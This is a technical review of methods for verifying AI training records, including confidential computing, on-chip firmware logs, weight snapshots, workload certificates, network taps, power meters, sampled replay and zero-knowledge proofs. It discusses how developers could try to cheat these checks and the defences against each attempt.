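A developer who can read *sk* from protected memory, perhaps through a side channel such as timing or memory-access patterns, can sign any log. Guo and colleagues argue that systems for verifying training should avoid depending on such secrets. They propose instead an "exclave", an environment that stops outsiders from changing code and data but lets the operator read everything. The only secret is the attestation key, which stays in a separate security processor.

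An exclave version of the training log would have no *sk*. The agent would send chain values straight to the security processor for signing. Guo and colleagues found that AMD's security processor returned a signed report in under 7 milliseconds, so a run whose steps take several seconds could get a hardware signature on every step with little delay.

Current SEV-SNP machines do not quite allow this, because the virtual machine has to hold a secret key for communicating with the security processor, and a thief could use that key instead. The researchers propose a firmware change that replaces the key with a page of memory that only the exclave and the security processor can access. They could not change AMD's firmware, so their prototype used a virtual TPM inside the confidential virtual machine, which is somewhat less secure.

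*VerifiableFL* also has a useful way of linking records from federated learning, in which several organisations train on their own data and combine the results. Each exclave signs a record containing hashes of its inputs, code and outputs. An auditor connects two records when an output hash in one equals an input hash in the other, building a graph of the whole job. If somebody changes the model between two stages, the hashes differ and the connection is missing. Skipping a stage gives the graph the wrong shape.

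The same method could divide a long training run into segments, each with a hash of the weights at its start and end. The auditor could then trace the weights from the first segment to the finished model, and the developer could not replace them during a restart without detection.

The whole system made training less than 12% slower than unprotected training. With one H100 in each of four machines, the overhead was 6% for DistilGPT2 and just under 10% for GPT-2, both small language models by current standards. Confidential virtual machines alone, without the exclave records, added 1% and 4% respectively. An audit of a simulated job with 100 participants and 1,000 rounds, which included checking all the signatures and building the graph, took 19 seconds. Checking the integrity of data on disk cut the speed of sequential reads by 62%.

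### Checking a GPU that cannot attest

Many GPUs still in use, including NVIDIA's A100, have no confidential-computing mode. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, September 2026) describes a design that works without one. An untrusted GPU does the heavy computation, and a confidential virtual machine on an AMD processor checks a random sample of it.

Their aim is to prove that a developer used differential privacy, a method that limits how much a model can reveal about any one person. During training, the software limits each example's influence on the model and adds random noise. Noise makes the model worse, which gives the developer a reason to cheat. At each step the protocol works like this:

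1. The GPU computes the gradient, which is the direction in which to adjust the weights, and commits to its answer.
2. The protected CPU secretly decides, with probability *p*, whether to check this step. If so, it recomputes the gradient from the same data and its own trusted copy of the model.
3. The CPU releases a random seed for the noise, and both sides update their copies of the model.

The GPU has to commit before the CPU decides, so it cannot save its cheating for unchecked steps. If it cheats on *M* steps, the chance of catching it at least once is

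1 − (1 − *p*)^*M*.

With *p* = 0.1, the chance of detection is 99.5% for 50 false steps but only 10% for a single one. Ge and colleagues accept this because, in the attacks they tried, fewer than 50 false steps gave a cheating developer little benefit. This threshold is specific to private training, so someone checking a loss curve would have to decide how many false points matter.

A GPU and a CPU add numbers in different orders, so rounding gives them slightly different results. The CPU must therefore tolerate small discrepancies, and a cheater could keep any tampering small enough to pass. To limit this, the protocol adds up the discrepancies on checked steps and aborts the run if the total exceeds a set limit.

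At *p* = 0.1, language-model training took 4.4% to 14.9% longer than the same private training without checks. Doing everything on the protected CPU would have taken 8.0 to 9.2 times as long. The checks ran in the background, but the CPU could fall behind. For RoBERTa-large on one task, raising *p* from 0.1 to 0.15 increased overhead from 13.5% to 30.2%.

The recomputed steps would also give the verifier some loss values that didn't depend on the GPU, which makes the method attractive for training metrics. It is unclear how far it can scale. Ge and colleagues tested it on one GPU and 64 virtual CPUs, fine-tuning language models of at most a few hundred million parameters rather than training them from scratch. Frontier training spreads each step over thousands of GPUs, so recomputing even one step on CPUs would take a very long time. Checking a small part of each chosen step might be practical,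 but it would catch less.

### No obligation to use it

Supporters of confidential virtual machines concede that a signed log shows only what ran in the signed environment. Petrie and Aarne write that the method makes records harder to falsify but doesn't stop developers from using other software without built-in guarantees.

In *VerifiableFL*, even a record from inside the signed environment proves only that the approved code produced a certain result at least once. A developer might run that code five times and hand over only the log with the best results.

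The concession matters much less when a developer wants to prove something about a particular model than when the question is whether the developer has trained something in secret. In the first case, a customer or regulator can refuse any model that comes without a signed log, and can use the final checkpoint hash to check whether the log belongs to that model.

Petrie and Aarne suggest that modified firmware could create an obligation by requiring accelerators to obtain a new licence periodically. The issuer could withhold the licence until auditors had received evidence that past use complied with the rules. This would need no new chips, but the manufacturer would have to write and sign the firmware. Petrie and Aarne also think confidential computing is probably insecure against sophisticated developers with unrestricted physical access. They suggest it may still be enough for domestic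 regulation, where a large effort to defeat it would be hard to hide, and that an international agreement could use it until more trusted hardware was ready.

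## Having the accelerator itself keep the record

A developer can choose not to use a confidential virtual machine, but cannot run a GPU without its firmware. On chips with secure boot, that firmware must carry the manufacturer's signature. If the manufacturer signed only firmware that keeps a record, those chips would record every job, whatever software the developer ran on top, so the record could be complete as well as authentic.

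Firmware can also copy the weights without relying on the developer's script, because the weights are in the accelerator's memory at every training step. Baker and colleagues think this approach gives a verifier the clearest view of what a chip has done, because a verifier using equipment outside the chip has to infer it.

### Snapshots of the weights

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a version that records very little:

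1. At random moments, perhaps once every ten days, the firmware briefly stops the chip and copies the part of its memory that holds weights. A large model occupies many chips, so each copy is only a shard, ω, of millions or billions of numbers.
2. The firmware computes the hash *h* = H(ω). The shard goes into the developer's own storage. The hash goes into memory that only the firmware can write to, or to a server that the verifier trusts.
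3. The developer keeps a training transcript, which consists of the settings (including the learning rate and the random seed), the training data in order, and regular checkpoints.
4. Inspectors later read the hashes from a sample of chips. For each hash, the developer has to produce a transcript that leads to those weights.

The timing has to be random because a developer who knew the schedule could load fake weights just beforehand. A shard can serve as a fingerprint because the settings, seed and data determine it almost exactly, and a different run has practically no chance of producing the same numbers.

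The verifier doesn't have to repeat the whole run to check a transcript. It starts from a checkpoint *W*(*i*), trains for *k* steps on the declared data, and compares its own result, *W′*(*i*+*k*), with the declared checkpoint. The segment passes if

‖*W*(*i*+*k*) − *W′*(*i*+*k*)‖ < ε,

where ε is a small allowance for hardware noise. Shavit suggests doing this on a small cluster that both sides trust, so that the developer's data never leaves it.

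Weight snapshots help verify some training metrics. The loss is calculated from weights and data, so a verifier with a checkpoint and the next batch can recalculate the loss at that step and compare it with the log. Rerunning the training should also reveal a false learning rate, because the rerun would end at different weights. Throughput and GPU utilisation aren't reflected in the weights, so snapshots can't confirm them.

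A dishonest developer would try to invent a transcript that fits the snapshot. The simplest way is to claim that ω was the model's random starting point and that no training had happened yet. To prevent this, Shavit would require every run to start from weights that a known random generator produces from a short seed, which the verifier can check. The same rule stops a developer from presenting one long run as several short ones. The firmware could also log a hash of the settings and data when training begins. The developer can't know at that point which weights the snapshot will capture, so it can't prepare a false history that leads to them. Logging this hash is hard in online reinforcement learning, where the model generates the data during training, so reward curves would have less protection than loss curves.

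It is unclear whether these defences are enough. Shavit takes the segment check from proof-of-learning, a method for showing who trained a model, and researchers have already found ways to fool that method. Shavit's version must withstand a stronger opponent, who knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the original run.

### How many chips to inspect

Shavit expects that a developer with unlimited access to a chip can eventually defeat its remote attestation. Inspectors would therefore examine a random sample of chips for logs and signs of tampering.

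The size of the sample depends on the size of the run. Suppose that a share *u* of the developer's chips took part, that each chip takes *f* snapshots a day on average, and that inspectors look at the last *D* days. The chance that a randomly chosen chip holds a relevant snapshot is

*q* = *u*(1 − e^(−*fD*)),

and *n* inspections find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

In one of Shavit's examples, a run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations occupies about 4,030 H100s for a year. If the developer owns 100,000 H100s, *u* is about 0.04. With *f* = 0.1 and *D* = 30, *q* is 0.038, and about 60 inspections a year give a 90% chance of catching the run. The method is practical only for large runs, because catching a run the size of GPT-3, which would need only ten H100s for a year, would take about 24,300 inspections.

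Snapshots also slow the run, because in synchronised training all the chips wait when one stops. At one snapshot per chip every ten days, a run on 4,030 chips would stop about 400 times a day, and a run on 100,000 chips about 10,000 times. If each stop lasted one second, the smaller run would lose about 0.5% of its time and the larger one about 12%. The verifier could ask for fewer snapshots, but in the example above, taking a tenth as many would require nearly four times as many inspections.

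### Workload certificates

A snapshot is of little use until someone matches it to a transcript. Baker and colleagues outline a design in which the hardware signs a fuller statement, called a workload certificate, for each job. The design relies mostly on the system software, meaning the firmware and operating system on the accelerators and on the CPUs that control them. Secure boot prevents this software from being replaced.

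1. When the developer loads a job, it declares in a fixed format whether the job is training or inference, and which memory locations or data packets hold the weights and data. The code needs no separate declaration, since the developer has to load it anyway.
2. The system software checks the declaration against the code and the data in the running job.
3. It signs a certificate, which might contain these fields:

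`certificate=409  job=training  code=b3c0...  data=91de...  weights_out=c55d...  gpu_hours=36`

The second step is the difficult one, because the system software can't assume that the data entering the cluster is training data and the data leaving it is the model. A developer could hide the real weights inside harmless-looking output, or generate training data within the cluster. The software therefore has to look for patterns that are hard to fake. During training, for example, chips repeatedly combine their results in an operation called all-reduce, which involves the real weights. If the memory that the developer has declared as weights plays no part in all-reduce, the declaration is suspect.

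These checks could run on the cluster itself. The verifier could instead run them under confidential computing, which would let it keep some tests secret from the developer. A third option is for the chips to sign a log that the verifier tests later on a trusted cluster. Baker and colleagues still consider detecting deliberately disguised weights and data an unsolved problem.

Shavit's firmware has a simpler form of the same problem, because different programs store weights in different places. The firmware could log the compiled code and the memory regions that the developer says hold weights, so that the two can be compared later. A stricter rule would let the chip run only code approved and signed by a server the verifier trusts, much as iPhones run only signed apps.

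The certificate above covers code, data and weights, but not the loss. To bind a loss curve, it would also need a hash of the metrics log, and the verifier would have to read the declared code to confirm that it calculates the loss from the declared weights and data. A confidential virtual machine requires the same check, but here the verifier could be more confident that the chips ran nothing else.

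### Hidden runs and decoy runs

That confidence depends on the record being complete. Besides withholding certificates, a developer could run a decoy. For example, it could train a small, harmless model for a week on 64 GPUs of a 4,096-GPU cluster while using the other 4,032 to train a model that an agreement forbids. The decoy's certificates and loss curve would be genuine, so checking its signatures would not reveal the other run.

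One remedy is for the chip to count the certificates it issues and sign the total when the verifier sends a nonce. The count must survive a power loss, and nobody must be able to lower it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest flash memory for such counters. Flash is too slow to count individual arithmetic operations and wears out with frequent writing, but a chip would issue certificates much less often. The chip could instead burn a microscopic fuse for each event, which is irreversible, but the number of fuses limits the count. The count should include jobs in progress, because otherwise a developer could cut the power just before a job ended and leave no trace of it.

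The chip could also store the certificates themselves where only the system software can edit them. A cheaper variant keeps them in ordinary memory and requires the chip to stay switched on. At start-up the verifier sends the chip an encrypted password, which the chip keeps in the same memory. If the chip can't return the password later, it has lost power, and some certificates may be missing.

Neither remedy exposes the decoy if the other chips issued no certificates. To expose it then, each certificate has to include the computing time it covers. In the example, the decoy accounts for 64 × 168 = 10,752 GPU-hours, so the developer has explained less than 2% of the 688,128 available across the cluster that week. The developer could claim that the other chips were idle, but the verifier could compare that claim with the building's electricity use.

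Periodic licences would put pressure on the developer before any audit, as they could with confidential computing. Here, Baker and colleagues would make renewal depend on the developer handing over the certificates. Each licence covers a set amount of computation. The issuer signs it and includes the chip's identity and a serial number, so the developer can't forge it, move it to another chip or use it twice. Intel already sells licences that unlock features on some of its processors, so the basic mechanism is familiar.

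Governments are unlikely to welcome a system that lets a rival switch off their data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest instead that a small, known group of the developer's own chips could issue the licences while the verifier monitors all communication with that group. The verifier would know about every licence but could not refuse one.

This fails if the developer can replace the firmware that does the counting. Owners of many chips can turn off secure boot. A firmware update could remove that option and make secure boot permanent, although earlier attempts by hardware companies had exploitable flaws. Baker and colleagues also propose a hardware counter that advances on every clock cycle the chip runs without approved firmware. Shavit points out that a developer might install the logging firmware only just before an inspection, so the chip would have to attest the update well in advance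 and block any return to an older version.

### A counter at 412 and 409 certificates

Suppose a chip's counter stood at zero on delivery. A year later the verifier sends a nonce, and the chip returns a signed total of 412. The developer hands over 409 certificates. All the signatures are valid, but serial numbers 118, 119 and 305 are missing.

The verifier now knows that the chip began three jobs that the developer hasn't accounted for, but not what they were. They may have been tests that crashed in the first minute, or the developer may have lost the files. The counter's design could also have caused the gap. O'Gara and colleagues mention counters that round up whenever the chip restarts, so that a power cut never lowers the total. That is sensible for a count of operations, but rounding up a certificate counter would create gaps that look like missing jobs, so this counter has to be exact.

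Computing time helps to separate these cases. Say that a meter on the chip recorded 8,000 hours of operation:

| | Innocent-looking gap | Suspicious gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hours on the meter | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Hours in the 409 certificates | 7,994 | 6,100 |
| Hours left for the three missing jobs | 6 | 1,900 |

A six-hour gap on one chip hardly matters, but if 4,000 chips each had a 1,900-hour gap, the missing jobs would total 7.6 million GPU-hours, more than twice what Shavit calculates for a training run of about 10^25 operations on H100s.

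The developer then has to explain the gap. If the chip also stored a hash of each certificate, the developer couldn't write a harmless replacement for number 305, because the hash wouldn't match. If the chip needed a receipt for each certificate to renew its licence, it would have slowed down months earlier. Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit.

### One large run in small pieces

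A developer could also certify every job but mislead the verifier by describing parts of one large training run as many small, unrelated ones. Petrie and Aarne propose sending operation counts along with the data. A component on each accelerator's data path keeps a table of every chip that has contributed to the accelerator's current data and the number of operations each has performed. It attaches this table to everything it sends. The receiving chip adds new entries to its own table and keeps the higher count when both tables list the same chip.

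The table prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, B's total would be 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. With the table, A has an entry of 2,000 for itself and an entry of 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a table for a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes accelerators normally exchange.

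The developer might try to reset the count by exporting a half-trained model and loading it again as if it were new data. To prevent this, an auditor could check where incoming data came from, or the system could delay its use. Petrie and Aarne calculate that reaching 10^27 operations this way would take at least 30 months if each job were limited to 10^26 operations and outside data were delayed three months.

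### Clusters with chips that don't log

A developer could connect chips that keep records to chips that don't. The chips that don't keep records could then exchange data without logging it, or a doctored CPU could send instructions to an unmodified accelerator and leave them out of the record.

Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip check its neighbours for a certificate, signed by the verifier, proving that they run the required software. Alternatively, the CPU in charge could list every chip in the cluster in the workload certificate, so that an unexpected addition or omission could be detected. Because a developer could swap a chip after this check, the chips would also have to encrypt their connection or periodically challenge each other.

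A separate cluster with no logging chips would escape these checks. To find one, the verifier needs to know which chips the developer owns. Shavit proposes an international directory to track each chip from the factory to its owner, which may be feasible because fewer than two dozen plants could make suitable chips in 2023. Some exemptions seem unavoidable, since people also use accelerators for work such as climate modelling. Shavit concedes that until someone can reliably tell such work from AI training, the guarantee would cover only the chips that the developer lets the verifier monitor.

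### What exists and what is missing

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires research and development (R&D), and speculative. The ratings are one researcher's judgement of the published literature, and companies may have made undisclosed progress. The table compares the parts of an on-chip record with what is already available.

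| Part | Available now | Still missing | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware attestation | Secure boot and signing keys on data-centre GPUs | Resistance to a state that owns the chip | Near-term if built on commercial products; requires R&D for the stronger version |
| Operation counts | Performance counters for debugging | Counters that the owner can't reset | Requires R&D |
| Workload certificates | A limited open-source version | Reliable checks on disguised weights and data | Requires R&D |
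| Transcript checks | Proof-of-learning methods | A method that is hard to fool | Requires R&D |
| Lapsing licences | Paid feature licences on some Intel processors | A secure version for AI accelerators | Requires R&D |

Besides attesting their firmware, current GPUs have performance counters that track operations, memory use and traffic between chips. But O'Gara and colleagues note that users can control and reset these counters, which helps with debugging but makes the counters poor evidence against the user.

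Some of the missing functions may not need new hardware. According to Petrie and Aarne, each NVIDIA GPU reportedly contains 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors, including one with access to the memory controllers. Firmware on that processor could in principle take Shavit's snapshots. NVIDIA would have to write and sign the firmware, and outsiders would find it hard to confirm that it did only what NVIDIA claimed.

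New hardware would take much longer. Ansari estimates six to eight years or more for the most important mechanisms, including about four years for the chips to become widespread. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to change the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to lose their value in frontier training.

### The cost of replacing chips

Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They chose 4 million because one study estimated that NVIDIA shipped nearly that many data-centre GPUs in 2023. The calculation is meant as an illustration and doesn't estimate what a real programme would cost. Shipments have continued since 2023, so replacing every chip now in use would cost more.

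A programme might need to replace some chips because some flaws are permanent. The first code a chip runs is often stored in read-only memory, which cannot be updated. Baker and colleagues also see a conflict in using the same chip to train models and to monitor the training. Security features can slow a chip down or delay its release, and customers mostly pay for speed.

One reply is that developers replace their accelerators every few years anyway, so a verifier that could wait for the next replacement would pay only for the added features. Ansari describes a design by Petrie for licence-checking circuits that would take up less than 1% of an H100's area, but suspects that protecting them against physical attack would take more space.

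For a verifier that needs a solution quickly, Petrie and Aarne suggest either updating the firmware on existing chips or adding a processor to a server's expansion slot to read the accelerator's memory directly. NVIDIA supports this kind of access for other purposes but currently blocks it in confidential-computing mode. The expansion slot is also easier to tamper with than a circuit inside the chip.

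Baker and colleagues would start with methods that are closer to ready and add on-chip records later. They also say existing security features might be good enough. In the meantime, developers could avoid detection by training models small enough to fit on chips without logging. Shavit expects this problem to shrink gradually as newer chips outperform older ones.

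## Checking the developer's record with evidence from outside its chips

In an accelerator that records its own work, security competes with speed and release dates. One hardware security expert told Baker and colleagues that it was "very difficult" to convince companies to give up performance for security. A separate monitoring device avoids this conflict because security is its main purpose. Its makers can keep it simple and publish the design so that both sides can inspect it. Technicians can fit it to accelerators already in use and, if it has a flaw, replace it without replacing the accelerators. Baker and colleagues concede that dedicated security devices have a poor record too, but they expect this kind of device to be easier to secure.

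Outside evidence can be physical, from equipment that monitors a cluster's traffic or electricity, or computational, from repeating or proving parts of the training.

### A separate processor next to the accelerator

In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne propose adding an independent "Guarantee Processor" to each accelerator, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The design would be open source so that outsiders could search it for backdoors. For stronger guarantees, they suggest giving the processor direct access to the accelerator's data path, so the verifier doesn't have to trust the accelerator's internal workings.

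The network card is a promising place for the monitor because a third party may be able to modify the card without the chipmaker's help. Like the expansion-slot processor, this monitor would be ready sooner than a redesigned chip but easier to tamper with. An enclosure that shows signs of tampering is enough to verify past training. For a promise about future training, the enclosure must also permanently disable the accelerator when someone breaks in, or the developer could remove the monitor and continue training.

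Petrie and Aarne guess that developers could bear an extra cost of 1% to 2% in typical cases and 5% if regulations required it. Writing in April 2025, they wanted the system ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the big data centres planned for this decade.

### Network taps and attested network cards

The servers in a large training run constantly exchange intermediate results and gradients. A network tap records or hashes this traffic. Cankaya and colleagues propose taps at the edge of the data centre, while taps between servers can capture the training traffic itself.

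Evidence from outside the developer's chips helps show that a logged computation took place. A developer who produces every record can invent records that agree with each other perfectly. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang call such inventions "phantom computations" in their June 2026 proposal, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. They propose a "network anchor", independent equipment that hashes the messages between servers during training. The developer must later show that the claimed calculations produce exactly those messages. The anchor can also check the number of steps by counting rounds of communication. If it observed 120,000 rounds and the log has 100,000 steps, the log is incomplete.

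The anchor could be a physical tap that the auditor owns, or a smart network card that attests its own firmware. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider the tap more secure against a well-resourced developer, but the card would work with existing infrastructure. The card's speed is a problem, because they say NVIDIA's BlueField-3 can hash about 10 gigabytes a second with SHA-256, while a 400-gigabit-per-second link can carry 50 gigabytes a second. They want an open tap design that can keep up with such a link, but nobody has built one yet.

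Even a fast tap records bytes that are hard to interpret. The software that moves data between GPUs splits it into pieces and adds some of them together on the way, and the layout changes with the settings. The bytes on the wire can't be compared with the numbers in the model until someone defines a fixed relationship between them.

Taps between servers also miss the traffic between GPUs inside a server. Baker and colleagues say that covering all of it would mean redesigning proprietary hardware, some of which is packaged with the accelerator. If the developer encrypts the links, as in confidential-computing mode, the tap needs the key to read the contents.

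### Power sensors

A power meter reveals nothing about the loss, but it can test a log's claims about throughput and show that chips were busy when the log has them idle. Baker and colleagues describe a check that compares the chip-hours on the meters with the chip-hours that the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × efficiency).

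Efficiency here is the share of the chip's peak arithmetic that goes into useful work. It differs from the GPU utilisation in a log, which is the share of time the chip was busy.

Suppose that a developer declares 10^25 operations on chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, and the verifier assumes an efficiency of 50%. The declared run would then account for about 5.6 million chip-hours. If the meters show 6.5 million, about 0.9 million are unaccounted for, enough for a secret run of about 1.7 × 10^24 operations. But an honest developer whose software reached only 43% would also have needed 6.5 million chip-hours. The verifier can't tell these cases apart without a good estimate of the efficiency, which ranges from under 1% to around 90% across different kinds of work.

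With more detailed measurements, the verifier could also estimate the number of operations from the energy used, or compare power draw over time with the pattern the declared job should produce. Both checks need a model of how the chip's power use depends on the type of arithmetic, memory traffic and temperature. While training Llama 3, Meta saw throughput vary by 1% to 2% as temperatures changed with the time of day.

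A developer can exploit the uncertainty in power measurements by declaring code full of useless operations, leaving them out of the real run and using the saved chip time for something else. Finer measurements reduce this uncertainty but cost more. A few meters can cover a whole building, while measuring each chip precisely may require a new part between every chip and its power supply. Inspectors would also need to check for unmetered cables and generators. Power sensors are therefore better at detecting a large undeclared run than a small change to a declared one.

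### Replaying a sample of steps

As in Shavit's transcript check, a verifier can test a logged loss by recalculating it from saved weights and data on a cluster that both sides trust. The verifier does this for a random sample of steps to limit the computation needed.

The odds follow the same formula as the protected CPU's random checks of a GPU. If 1% of steps are checked and 500 steps are false, the chance of missing every false step is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%.

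| False steps | Chance of missing all, 1% checked | Chance of missing all, 5% checked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% |
| 20 | 82% | 36% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% |
| 500 | 0.7% | Practically zero |

Sampling works well against a developer who fakes a large part of a run, but if the verifier samples only 1% of steps, a developer who removes a 20-step spike from the loss curve would probably go undetected. The verifier could also check every step around a suspicious or important part of the curve.

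The arithmetic assumes that the developer has committed to the record before learning which steps the verifier will check, and that every check of a false step exposes it. The second assumption can fail if the developer's code is dishonest. Baker and colleagues give the example of "training" code that reads finished weights hidden in the data and copies them into the model. A replay would reproduce the result exactly. To prevent this, the verifier could require every update to have the form

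*W*(*i*+1) = *W*(*i*) + *u*(*g*(1), ..., *g*(*i*)),

where *W* is the weights, *g* is the gradient at each step and *u* is a short, simple rule. The verifier would run the parts of the code separately and calculate some gradients by another method. A cheater would then have to hide the trick inside the calculation of the loss, where the verifier could concentrate other checks.

A developer could also join segments from different runs. Only the few steps at the joins would be false, so random sampling would rarely find them. A better defence is to run a test that takes little compute on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights.

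### Telling rounding errors from cheating

Replay on a different kind of GPU, like a check on a CPU, produces rounding differences, so the verifier needs a tolerance that allows for them but is too small for a cheater to exploit.

Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) set the allowance by experiment in *OVIG*. Their system is for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model. Before the job, they run the same training honestly on different GPUs and measure how far the gradients differ. The company then trains the model and commits to its record on a blockchain. A committee replays randomly chosen segments and rejects the work if the gradients differ by more than they did in the honest runs.

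They compare gradients because later operations, such as clipping and scaling, can shrink the effect of cheating on the weights. They also look at the whole spread of differences, since a single average could hide a large change to a few values.

Su and colleagues tested this on language, image-recognition and image-generation models with ten kinds of GPU. The cheating company skipped data, reused old updates, trained at lower precision or tampered with its inputs. In the hardest test, it knew the rule and made the most harmful change that would stay within the limit. None of the attacks succeeded. The attack in the hardest test did defeat three older methods, each in at least one setting. One of those methods was proof-of-learning, the basis of Shavit's transcript check. *OVIG* wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest segments when the training settings stayed the same, and at most 1.1%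 when they changed.

Saving evidence every 2,000 steps instead of every step cut storage by a factor of 1,996 for a Qwen3 language model. The checks added 14.3% to the computation, not counting the initial calibration. That is a good result for fine-tuning, but the method does not cover attacks on the optimiser's stored state, the running averages that many training methods use to set each update. It also requires an honest majority on the committee and does not keep training data private during disputes, so a developer with secret data would probably insist on a trusted cluster. To check a loss curve, the verifier would also need a separate allowance for the loss.

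### A witness on the developer's machine

Liu and Sharma do the checking while training is still under way. Their *Training Witnesses* system (September 2026) runs next to the training program and produces a chain of signed records. At each step:

1. It makes a sketch of the weights, which is a much smaller set of numbers calculated from them, and hashes it. It also hashes the training data and the optimiser's state.
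2. The training program updates the weights, and the system records the new sketch and optimiser state.
3. A random number derived from the record decides whether to check the step. In the main tests this happened 1% of the time.
4. If so, the system repeats the update and compares the results.
5. It signs the record with a key that it uses only once, and derives the next key from it.

The developer can't save its cheating for unchecked steps, because the decision depends on a record that already includes the result.

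Sketching is faster than hashing all the weights. For a weight matrix θ, the system calculates the sketch θ*Q*, where *Q* is a fixed random matrix with only *l* columns. Any change to a row of θ that leaves the sketch the same has to alter at least *l* + 1 weights in that row. For example, if each row has 4,096 weights and the sketch has 41 columns, a cheater has to change at least 42 weights in a row, and balance those changes carefully, to keep the sketch the same.

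Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to about 2 billion parameters. Training a 2.02-billion-parameter model on two H100s took at most 1.19 times as long with the system as without it, and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The system detected nearly all data tampering on the scale needed to poison a model. Someone can verify the finished record on a single processor core without storing all of it.

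The mathematical guarantee is weaker against a change that leaves the sketch the same. Even when the system checks a step with such a change, it compares only the optimiser's state and one randomly chosen weight, so the 0.7% figure doesn't apply. The evidence of protection against this attack comes from experiments. In a 100-million-parameter model, the sketch caught every harmful change optimised to evade it, and the changes that escaped in another test had almost no effect on the model's output.

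The bigger weakness is the signing program. It runs on the developer's machine, and its keys are hidden only by obfuscation, which scrambles a program to make it hard to understand or alter. The fast version assumes that the developer can't extract, change or imitate the program. Liu and Sharma gave an AI agent, Kimi K3, eight hours to forge a record, and it failed. They don't describe this as a full security audit, and a developer with a valuable model at stake could spend far longer. Attested hardware would normally protect the keys and the program. Their slower alternative is a cryptographic proof that the signing program ran correctly.

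The records also have no field for the loss, so a developer could train honestly, pass every check and publish an invented loss curve next to the certificate. The replayed step already calculates the loss, so this looks easy to fix, but the system would still have to record the value and compare it.

### Proving sampled steps cryptographically

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation followed stated rules without revealing its private inputs. The verifier needs neither a trusted chip nor a copy of the model, but the proof is slow to produce. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that proving one step of low-rank fine-tuning, which trains only a small add-on to a model, takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. That is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself.

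Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think sampling could make proofs affordable for much larger runs:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that covers the model design, starting weights and dataset.
2. During training, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate results in each layer, and the network anchor hashes the messages between servers.
3. The auditor picks a step and some random positions in its results.
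4. The developer repeats the step from saved weights and proves that the chosen values follow from the committed inputs and match the network traffic.

If an error affects 1% of positions, checking 4,605 of them would miss it with probability 0.99^4605, or about 10^−20. Earlier systems proved a whole-number approximation of the training, while this system would reproduce the GPU's actual rounding. It includes the operations for calculating the loss, so an auditor could in principle ask for a proof of a logged loss value.

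The costs below are estimates, because nobody has built the whole system. They are for a training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, with a budget of $100 million.

| Part | Estimated share of training cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making every calculation exactly repeatable | 1.6% to 8.2% | Tests on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight H100s |
| Hashing during training | 0.5% to 1.5% | Projection for an improved program |
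| Proofs for sampled checks | About 0.33% | Calculation for a mix of small and large checks |
| Total | About 2% to 10% | |

A proof of one full step would take an estimated seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000, so the auditor would mostly ask for smaller proofs.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for purpose-built verification chips. Their timeline depends on progress with 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving backpropagation, the calculation of gradients, in the GPU's own number format. Their first target is a model with a million parameters, and failure would mean redesigning the protocol. The proposal doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, so it can't verify reward curves. It also doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for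 each word and include some of the largest models.

### Objections to relying on outside evidence

Outside equipment provides only indirect evidence of what a chip did, so Baker and colleagues think it is most suitable when a small amount of undeclared computing would do little harm. The same amount of computing will become more dangerous as developers learn to train capable models with less computation.

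Installation is another difficulty. Precise monitoring might need a sensor or tap for every accelerator, and one estimate put NVIDIA's 2024 shipments of H100s alone at 1.5 to 2 million. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

Replay makes secrecy difficult because the verifier needs the developer's weights, data and code. A trusted cluster helps, but someone has to build it, and if it uses the same model of chip as the developer, it may contain the same backdoor. Baker and colleagues suggest that the developer adapt its code to also run on the verifier's hardware, but this would increase the rounding differences.

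### Using signatures and outside evidence together

A signature can commit the developer to a logged value before the verifier chooses which steps to check. Replaying a chosen step can then show whether its logged value is correct.

| Logged metric | Outside evidence | What a hardware signature adds |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Replay from saved weights and data | Fixes the value before the check |
| Learning rate | Replay, which ends at different weights if the rate is false | Links the setting to a particular run |
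| Reward | Replay with saved random seeds, still an open problem for proofs | Shows which approved program scored the answers |
| Throughput | Power use and network traffic | Links the reading to a particular machine |
| GPU utilisation | Power use, approximately | Shows which approved program took the reading |

The obvious way to combine these methods is to run the signing program from *Training Witnesses* in a confidential virtual machine and add the loss to its records. The developer would then have to defeat the hardware's protection to steal the signing key. In case the key was stolen, a verifier with its own cluster could still replay a sample, using workload certificates to identify the code and data. On a large cluster, the verifier would also have to consider the overhead of signing on many machines.

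Taps and power sensors would look for work that nobody signed.

Combining evidence from the GPU and the network is safer only if the two sources don't fail together. An attested BlueField card and an attested GPU both depend on NVIDIA, so a stolen NVIDIA signing key could compromise both. A physical tap owned by the verifier would still provide an independent record of the traffic.

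## What attestation on current accelerators covers

Most of the designs so far rely at some point on a signature from the GPU, so whether existing chips are good enough for signed training logs depends partly on what that signature covers. On current NVIDIA GPUs, it covers the chip's identity, firmware and configuration, but not the job the chip is running.

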